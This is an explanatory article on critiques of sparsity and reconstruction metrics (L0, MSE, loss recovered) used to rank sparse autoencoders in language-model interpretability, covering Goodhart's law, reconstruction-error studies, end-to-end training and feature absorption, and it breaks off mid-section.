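# Critiques of sparsity and reconstruction as measures of sparse autoencoder quality

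## What do L0, mean squared error and loss recovered measure, and why were sparse autoencoders ranked by them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned units, called latents, from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept the language model uses. Researchers who introduced new SAE designs in 2023 and 2024 compared them mainly on how few latents an SAE needed for each input and how closely the sum of those latents matched the original activity. Critics have since argued that an SAE can improve on both measures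 while its latents become less faithful to the model's concepts, or no more useful.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model used in many SAE experiments, this vector has 768 entries.

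Most entries, or neurons, don't track a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. An activation is then the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap if they outnumber the dimensions, which is the starting point of the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The number of directions that are almost at right angles is far larger and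 grows exponentially with n. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the features that overlap with it appear weakly present too. If features are rare, few occur together, and the interference stays small enough for the network to filter out.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

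The same rarity offers a way to undo the overlap. A long list of numbers can often be recovered from a shorter one if the long list is mostly zeros, though this is impossible in general. The study of such recovery is called compressed sensing. Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, applies the idea when the directions are unknown. It searches for a set of directions such that every activation is close to a sum of only a few of them. If the language model builds its activations from a few features at a time, then directions that give short and accurate sums are good candidates for those features. Researchers came to rank SAEs by measures of these two properties, how short the sums are and how accurate.

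### The ReLU autoencoder

An SAE carries out this search with two matrices. In the standard version, which Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent activations f(x), and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent either fires with positive strength or stays at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The b terms are constant offsets. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. Stronger dictionary learning algorithms exist, but they preferred SAEs because SAEs scale to billions of activations,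 and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … )

The squared distance rewards accuracy, the L1 norm (the sum of the latent activations) penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, needs a slope to follow, and L0 has none because a small change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally moves it by a whole unit. The L1 norm has a slope that pushes every active latent towards zero, so it replaces L0 during training. However, halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder direction would halve the L1 term without changing the reconstruction or the number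 of active latents. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues held every decoder direction at length one.

The substitution has a side effect known as shrinkage. L1 penalises strong firing as well as frequent firing, so training makes latent activations too weak. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through the case of a single feature in one dimension that is either present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0). When the feature is present, the SAE should output 1. If it outputs a, its loss is (a − 1)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the trained SAE outputs 0.9. More generally, a feature of strength g comes out as g − λ/2, and one weaker than λ/2 comes out as 0. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, SAE reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations at every layer but the last. Statisticians know the same effect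 from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

### What the numbers measure

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, an L0 of 50 means that about 50 latents are active on a typical token and the rest are zero.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. Because MSE depends on the scale of the activations, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. A normalised MSE of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Other papers call this quantity the fraction of variance unexplained.

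A reconstruction can have a small error and still miss something that the language model depends on, since MSE gives equal weight to every direction in the space. Loss recovered tests the reconstruction by its consequences. The experimenter runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The score compares the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next) under three conditions:

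loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

Here H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and H0 is the loss when the activations are set to zero. Perfect reconstructions score 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered scores look high because their floor is the model's loss when activations are replaced with zeros. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists the losses for Gemma-7B, whose normal loss on their test text was 2.54. At layer 20, zeroing the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its results) raised the loss to 19.59, while zeroing only the output of that layer's MLP raised it to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the model's loss therefore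 has a loss recovered of 99.4% on the residual stream and 31% on the MLP output. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the model with the SAE spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. For this reason, some later papers report the plain increase in loss. Both scores rank SAEs at one site in one model the same way, because loss recovered is a linear rescaling of the increase in loss.

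### How to read a frontier plot

With a fixed dictionary, an SAE can nearly always reconstruct the original more accurately by using more latents, so neither sparsity nor accuracy means much alone. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of the same design and width at different settings of λ and plot each as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and a measure of fidelity on the vertical axis. The curve through the best points is that design's sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

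Two hypothetical SAEs, A and B, have different designs but the same number of latents, 16,384, and are trained on the same layer of the same model. Both have an L0 of 50. A has a loss recovered of 0.95 and B of 0.97, so B lies directly above A on the plot and ranks higher. The designs can also be compared at equal loss recovered. If a sparser SAE of B's design reaches 0.95 at an L0 of 25, then B's design needs half as many active latents as A's for the same fidelity. A third SAE with an L0 of 100 and a loss recovered of 0.98 ranks neither above nor below B, because it has higher fidelity but uses more active latents. When one design's curve lies above another's at every L0, the better design's inventors call it a Pareto improvement, meaning that it is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

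Such comparisons are fair only between autoencoders of equal width, or with some correction for width. A wider dictionary has more directions to choose from, and Gao and colleagues pointed out that this makes a low MSE easier to reach regardless of the latents' quality.

### Why the field settled on it

There is no list of a language model's true features that could be used to grade an SAE's latents, and researchers haven't settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as any property a human can understand, or as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition but conceded that it was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but reported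 that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory".

Human judgement was the main alternative, and it is slow. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had five people rate latents from 81 SAEs. Their 405 ratings covered five of the roughly 131,000 latents in each SAE. The paper's frontier scores came from about two million tokens of text and needed no human raters. Anyone can compute L0, MSE and loss recovered for any SAE on any model, without labelled data or a view about which concepts the model should contain.

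There was also a theoretical reason to rank SAEs this way. If the superposition picture is right, a dictionary of the true features would give codes that are both sparse and accurate, so a good SAE should score well. Several of the papers that competed on the frontier said in passing that a good score might not be evidence of a good SAE.

### Four designs from 2024

The best-known new designs of 2024 all changed how an SAE selects its active latents, and all of them came with frontier plots.

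The Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly they activate. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer shrinks the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that, across models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs matched the fidelity of ordinary SAEs with about half the L0, even though the ordinary SAEs had 50% larger dictionaries to equalise training compute. Most of the gap remained when they rescaled and shifted the latent activations of a trained ordinary SAE to correct for shrinkage, which suggests that gated training also found better directions.

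TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k and training minimises only the squared error. Gao and colleagues found that, at 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a better frontier than ReLU SAEs and one comparable to that of Gated SAEs.

JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and set activations below it to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. An ordinary ReLU encoder can remove weak false activations only by shrinking the true ones as well. The training loss penalises L0 itself. Because L0 is a count and has no usable gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated one in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations consistently better than Gated SAEs at a given L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called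 the design "a mild improvement".

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened the TopK rule by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, rather than k for each input. A simple input can then use one latent and a complicated one more than 80, while the average stays at k. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Against JumpReLU, the result depended on the measure of fidelity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the lower MSE at every sparsity level tested, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only at the sparsest level, k = 16. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the BatchTopK design.

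Most of this work also checked whether people could still interpret the latents. Raters judged Gated latents about as interpretable as ordinary ones, and JumpReLU latents about as interpretable as Gated and TopK ones. Researchers ranked the designs by their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and used these studies only to confirm that interpretability had not declined. Bussmann and colleagues ran no such study, but inferred from BatchTopK's similarity to TopK that its latents would be comparably interpretable. By 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shu, Wu and colleagues, listed thirteen variants of the basic design.

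### Probes and Goodhart's law

A different kind of test starts with a concept that a person has chosen and labelled. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs a yes or no, for instance on whether a text is in French. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain that information in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum, but this alone does not show that the language model uses it.

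In k-sparse probing, the classifier may use only the k most relevant entries of its input. Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to neurons in 2023, and it transfers directly to SAEs. If one latent or a few are enough to detect French text, the SAE has probably isolated something close to that concept. Gao and colleagues used k = 1 on 61 labelled datasets and recorded the latent that gave the best classifier for each. The test takes little compute but, as they noted, depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It also gives an SAE no credit for real features that the datasets don't label.

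The worry about the frontier itself is an instance of Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. A school judged by exam results can raise them by teaching better or by drilling old exam papers, and drilling becomes more attractive as more depends on the results. SAEs face this pressure twice, because training pushes each one directly towards low error and sparse activity, and researchers then use the same two quantities to choose among designs, widths and settings.

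## Why might a better score on these measures not mean a better autoencoder?

The argument that the frontier can mislead has three premises. First, researchers want SAEs for their latents, which should match the features the language model uses and help people understand or control it. Second, low L0 and accurate reconstruction tend to accompany such latents but don't guarantee them. Third, researchers who optimise hard for low L0 and accurate reconstruction may get SAEs that achieve both without such latents. If all three hold, a better score is still evidence of a better SAE, but the evidence is weaker the harder researchers optimise for the score.

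Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications such as mechanistic interpretability, not to improve the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, described the goal as capturing the variables that actually cause the model's behaviour. These goals can differ, since a latent that reliably detects spam is useful even if the language model never uses its direction. Gurnee called reconstruction error and sparsity easy-to-optimise proxies and asked, "How much are we proxy gaming?" Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in June 2024 that its metrics were "only proxies for interpretability". Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, cited Goodhart's law, but did so to defend a new training method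 against that objection.

None of them concluded that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier was useless, and all but Gurnee used some version of it to compare SAEs in the same work. The broader claim that gains on the frontier often don't improve performance on practical tasks rests on benchmarks from 2025.

### An infinitely wide autoencoder

Gao and colleagues described the extreme case in a footnote. Suppose an SAE has unlimited latents but only one may fire on each input. That latent contributes a single direction, multiplied by a strength. If the decoder directions are packed densely enough, one of them points very close to any given activation, and firing its latent at the right strength almost exactly reproduces the activation. For an activation of length one, at an angle θ from the nearest decoder direction, the best reconstruction has a squared error of sin²θ. As the directions fill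 the space, θ and the reconstruction error shrink to zero, while L0 stays at 1.

This dictionary contains no information about the language model, because the same directions would work equally well for any other model. Two activations from sentences about Paris would usually fire different latents, and nothing in those latents would show that the sentences share a topic. Gao and colleagues called such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also noted that it needs no training, because their SAEs start with an encoder that mirrors the decoder, and at infinite width those starting weights are already optimal.

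No real SAE comes close to this limit. Covering every direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions with a squared error below 10% would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. Real activations occupy only part of the space, so fewer would be enough, but Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million. The footnote proves that an SAE can score perfectly even if its latents are worthless, but it doesn't show how wide an SAE must be before the score becomes misleading.

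Braun and colleagues pointed to a limiting case, requiring only finitely many latents, in which every training example has its own latent. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a step in that direction: feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Sparsity can also distort latents at ordinary widths. A specific latent may activate in place of a general one on some inputs where both apply (feature absorption), or one latent may combine concepts that could vary independently (a composite latent).

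Reconstruction becomes trivial when L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so with 768 active latents, almost any dictionary can reproduce one exactly if the latents can take any positive or negative value. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is informative only when L0 is far below the number of dimensions.

Width also affects how much information a given L0 can convey, so MSE comparisons need SAEs of equal width. Picking one latent out of 32,768 conveys 15 bits, while picking one out of 16.8 million conveys 24, so each active latent in the wider SAE can describe the activation more precisely. Gao and colleagues called it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs for the lowest MSE with a given amount of compute, although they did so themselves. They reasoned that people want an SAE for its latents and use reconstruction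 only as a means of finding them, whereas people mostly want a language model for its predictions and can compare losses directly.

### The tanh penalty

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, described a design that scored better while its latents became harder to understand. To avoid shrinkage, the team replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which rises near zero and then levels off. This penalty pushes a barely firing latent towards zero as hard as L1 does, but it puts no pressure on a strongly firing latent and so doesn't weaken it.

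The new SAEs improved the frontier of L0 against loss recovered, "often by a wide margin". But many more of their latents fired very frequently, some on over 10% of inputs, and the team found the latents much harder to interpret. L0 doesn't show this because it is the average number of latents active per token. Fifty latents that fire on every token give an L0 of 50, and so do 50,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The team tried a wide range of settings without success, then set the method aside.

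Within months, the case against the tanh penalty looked weaker. In June, Anthropic found that TopK and Gated SAEs also had more high-frequency latents than ordinary SAEs. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. At k = 20 the frequent latents looked acceptable, so the team suggested it might have judged the tanh penalty too harshly, at least for wide and very sparse SAEs. By August the problem had disappeared from its tanh SAEs. The team's best guess was that other changes to its training procedure had helped, but it hadn't tested which. The February SAEs did have a better score and worse latents, but the tanh penalty alone was probably not the cause.

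### The zero-ablation baseline

Loss recovered has a different fault, which concerns how good an SAE looks in absolute terms. Suppose that a language model has a loss of 3.0 on some text. When an experimenter sets the activations at one layer to zero, a procedure called zero ablation, the loss rises to 12.0. With an SAE's reconstructions in their place, it is 3.2. Then

loss recovered = (3.2 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0) = 8.8 / 9.0 ≈ 97.8%

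A rise of 0.2 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before. The score still looks almost perfect, but only because its floor is the loss with zeroed activations.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested a fairer floor, mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation. If mean ablation gave a loss of 7.0 in the example, the same SAE would score 95%. The change matters more for bad SAEs. An SAE whose latents never fire can still output the average activation through its constant term. It would score 56% on the usual scale and zero with mean ablation as the floor.

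The score can exceed 100%. For the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, some SAE reconstructions gave a lower loss than the original activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a difference between the text they used and the text Gemma was trained on. At that site, even replacing the activations with their average lowered the loss.

Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much pretraining compute an ordinary language model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can match that of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute. That is why their GPT-4 SAE scored nearly perfectly on loss recovered but far worse on this measure. The measure requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but many researchers lack.

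The choice of floor doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs at one site, so this fault can't explain how a worse SAE could outscore a better one.

Gurnee raised a further objection. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the original and the spliced model both give that token 30%, their losses on it are equal, even if they spread the other 70% over entirely different words. Gurnee preferred the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution:

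KL = Σ P(t) · log (P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. P(t) is the original model's probability for that token, and Q(t) is the spliced model's. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

### Gurnee's test of reconstruction errors

MSE treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. Gurnee tested whether such errors affect the model equally, using GPT-2 small and public SAEs of about 24,600 latents each. For each SAE reconstruction of an activation, he drew a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, so both substitutes had the same squared error. He ran the model with each substitute in turn and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions over about two million tokens.

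In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. Gurnee checked several possible causes:

- Shrinkage was not responsible. Giving the original activation the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, barely affected the predictions.
- Errors could have built up across a passage, because SAE errors on different tokens may be correlated while random ones are not. When Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the SAE still did more than twice the damage at that token.
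- A few disastrous tokens did not drive the average, since the whole distribution of KL values was higher. Individual cases varied widely, however. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random vector, and many did far more.

The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee concluded that SAE errors were systematic, and that reducing reconstruction error might not make SAEs more faithful.

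Gurnee didn't know the reason but listed several candidates. One was that random vectors made an unfair comparison. Suppose a model's activations have 1,000 dimensions but 500 of them barely affect its output. About half of a random vector's squared error then falls in those 500, whereas an SAE's error may fall mainly in the dimensions that matter. Another candidate was that the L1 penalty discourages SAEs from representing anything that needs many latents at once. GPT-2 small encodes a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so position alone might require 20 active latents. A mention of Central Park might need latents for the park, New York City, New York State and the United States. Gurnee also considered features that are not straight directions, too little training, and some peculiarity of GPT-2.

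In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced the uniformly random directions with random directions that reflect how real activations vary. Against this baseline, the SAE errors were "no longer pathologically high". This result supports the suspicion that Gurnee's random vectors were too harmless, and it removes most of the reason to think that SAEs make unusually damaging errors. But MSE will still misjudge damage if errors of equal size do more harm in some directions than in others, because it measures only their size.

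Separate evidence supports Gurnee's claim that the errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs had lower average error, but their errors were largest on mostly the same passages as in smaller SAEs.

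### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues argued that MSE gives ordinary SAEs the wrong training goal, because a feature can account for much of the variation in the activations and still matter little to what the model does. An SAE with limited width that keeps splitting features may therefore devote latents to details of the text that the model barely uses. This wouldn't matter if activations contained only a small, fixed set of true features, because an SAE could find all of them.

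Their end-to-end SAE therefore has no reconstruction term. During training, the SAE's output replaces the activation, the rest of the frozen language model runs as usual, and the loss is

loss = KL(original predictions, spliced predictions) + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … )

λ and the latent activations f(x) have the same roles as in the ordinary loss. A second version adds the squared error between the original and the spliced model's activations at every later layer. Neither version includes this error at the layer where the SAE sits.

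The team trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small and compared three at layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. They counted a latent as alive if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Training objective | L0 | Latents alive | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

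At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but doubling the training data for the ordinary SAEs or widening them by two thirds didn't noticeably close the gap. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the end-to-end SAEs were trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measured. But the size of the advantage shows that many of the latents that ordinary SAEs use to lower MSE contribute little to the model's predictions.

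The version that matched only the predictions reached nearly the same output with very different activations at the later layers, so the spliced model may have been computing its answer in another way. It also learned quite different latents when the team trained it twice from different random starting weights. Many dictionaries can evidently produce the same predictions, and they can't all contain the model's own features. Matching the later layers as well largely solved both problems. Activations in those layers stayed close to those ordinary SAEs produced, and separate training runs learned similar latents.

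Braun and colleagues asked whether they were breaking Goodhart's law by training on a quantity that others used for evaluation. They answered that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so researchers ought to optimise for that directly. Their own experiment weakens this answer, because the SAE trained only to preserve the network's predictions scored well on them but was still unfaithful to the computation between the SAE and those predictions.

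Automated ratings gave no sign that the latents had become harder to understand. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used it to predict when the latent would fire. At similar L0, the version that also matched later layers scored the same as ordinary SAEs, and at a similar increase in loss, it scored higher at two of the three layers tested. However, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that pushing an activation along an end-to-end latent's direction didn't affect the model's output more than pushing it along an ordinary latent's direction. A larger effect would have been expected if end-to-end training had found directions that were individually more important.

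### The case for the frontier

Defenders of the frontier could point to evidence that the new designs had not sacrificed interpretability for a better score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the most careful check, in their Gated SAE paper. Five people rated 150 latents from SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing whether each came from a Gated or an ordinary SAE, and judged whether it had a clear explanation. A "no" counted as 0, a "maybe" as 1 and a "yes" as 2.

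Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). A large loss of interpretability is therefore unlikely, but these results don't establish that the better frontier made latents easier to understand. The raters were all either authors or their colleagues. They judged each latent mainly by the text on which it fired most strongly. This tests whether a person can describe a latent, but not whether the language model uses it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that such ratings might correlate only weakly with finding causally meaningful directions or with practical usefulness.

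Anthropic reached a similar result in June when its researchers scored 100 latents without knowing their origin and found no discernible difference between TopK, Gated and ordinary SAEs. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave stronger evidence for the newer designs. The team used Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, to predict which of two texts would activate a latent, or which of two latents a text would activate. At equal MSE, the newer designs did better on these tests than ordinary SAEs. This answered the team's own earlier worry that the new designs might have a lower L0 only because they optimise it more directly.

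However, the evidence is partly circular. The team wrote that it had a "strong prior" that a lower combined loss for reconstruction and sparsity meant better latents. It then chose its interpretability tests from a larger set by checking which ones gave better scores as that loss fell. It used ordinary SAEs to make this choice, so the later comparison between designs could still have gone the other way. But the chosen tests' agreement with the loss is not independent evidence for the loss.

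A more modest defence of these measures is that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. Latents can't explain what an SAE fails to reconstruct, and Braun and colleagues cited earlier work in which a significant share of some features' effects on the model passed through the reconstruction error. In some settings, MSE also tracks fairly well how much an SAE damages the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues varied only an SAE's width, the KL divergence followed MSE along a smooth curve, though this relationship could fail if they changed k after training. In an online discussion of their paper, they added that a reliable recipe for training SAEs would let researchers reach the method's real limits sooner, with less doubt about whether poor results came from a badly trained SAE.

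A good SAE has to preserve what the model uses, but it may not need to reconstruct everything in the activation. Gao and colleagues' formulas for how MSE falls with width fitted much better when they included an error that no increase in width removes. They suggested that part of this error might be unstructured noise in the activations, in which case an SAE that reconstructed everything would be using latents to represent noise. Braun and colleagues found a direction that mattered little to the model's output. An ordinary SAE reproduced it accurately, but one of their end-to-end SAEs did not.

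Later work gives direct evidence that a good score does not guarantee a good autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compared SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on versions with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAEs trained with limited compute from different random starting weights. Their reconstruction error could appear to have settled while decoder directions from different runs matched barely better than those of random dictionaries.

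## How does pressure for sparsity produce feature absorption?

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stops firing on some inputs that fit the concept, because a more specific latent already adds the general concept's direction there. In the simplest cases, this lowers an SAE's L0 without making the reconstruction less accurate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect. Its main example was a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on the word "short".

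### Parent and child features

Absorption arises between features that form a hierarchy. A parent feature is present whenever its child is, but may also occur without it. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", "sun" and "silver". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post from members of the team, argued that most concepts belong to some parent-child pair, such as "animal" and "dog" or "number" and "3".

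Suppose a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short". Its activation on "short" contains both, so an SAE whose latents match the two features has to fire two latents. Training can save one of them through two changes, which happen together:

1. The decoder direction of the "short" latent shifts until it adds "starts with S" as well as "short".
2. The encoder of the "starts with S" latent shifts until this latent no longer fires on "short", where the reconstruction would otherwise contain its direction twice.

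The SAE now reconstructs "short" from one latent as accurately as it did from two.

The encoder can make an exception for one word because its weights are separate from the decoder's. It measures how much "starts with S" an activation contains and subtracts how much "short" the activation contains. The latent therefore fires on "sun", where there is nothing to subtract, but stays at zero on "short", where the two amounts cancel. The latent's decoder direction is still purely "starts with S", and the texts on which it fires most strongly all contain S words, so neither reveals the exception.

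### A toy case

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They represented four features as orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The SAE learned a parent latent that fired only when the child was absent, and a child latent whose direction combined both features. It still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

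| Features present | Share of inputs | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | both latents at 1 | child latent at 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | none | none |

With one latent per feature, this pair contributes 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 to the average L0. With absorption, it contributes 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The expected L1 norm falls less, from 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27. This is because the sum of two directions of length one at right angles has length √2, so a child latent with a decoder direction of length one must fire at about 1.41 to reproduce it. In the follow-up post, the trained SAE's latent fired at 1.42. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the SAE with absorption would rank above the SAE with the correct latents on a frontier plot.

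### The proof

The first account of absorption in language models offered sparsity as a likely cause. A post titled *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction (ft. absorption)* then sketched a proof, using "elephant" and "animal" as the child and the parent, and the paper's appendix contains a fuller version. It describes the degree of absorption with a number δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). If f₁ is the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, the two latents have these weights:

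| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0, which is correct for any δ. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. If both features occur together with probability p₁₁ and the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected L1 is

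p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises. Any L1 penalty therefore favours more absorption, and reconstruction error doesn't push back.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, which exaggerates the drop in the latents' total activity. Its formula gives 0.25 for the toy case rather than 0.27. With the direction held at length one, the total activity when both features are present is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. L0 falls only when δ reaches 1, because the parent latent counts as active until then.

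This result applies to one family of SAEs and assumes that the two features are at right angles, that each has a fixed strength, and that the child never occurs without its parent. It shows that the training objective favors moving away from the correct latents, but not that absorption is the best possible solution or that training always reaches it. Chanin and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in further toy experiments.

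When the parent feature's strength varied, absorption became partial. A single latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't represent a change in only one. The parent latent made up the difference by firing weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and didn't fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75.

Absorption can occur even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. In one experiment from the follow-up post, the parent was present in 95% of the child's appearances. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.61 under a weak L1 penalty and didn't fire at all under a penalty four times as strong. With the stronger penalty, the child latent fired at 0.70 on inputs that contained only the child. If its direction was an equal mix of the two features, as the other activations suggest, it reconstructed the child at half strength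 and also added the absent parent at half strength. A strong penalty can evidently favor absorption even when it makes reconstruction less accurate.

Absorption also appeared when the team packed ten features into nine dimensions, forcing them to overlap. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), toy studies generally find the same pattern, in which ordinary SAEs can learn the right features in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when the features form a hierarchy.

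### Why a fixed L0 doesn't help

A TopK SAE can gain from absorption even though its L0 is always k, because if it doesn't need one of its k active latents for the parent, it can use that one to represent something else.

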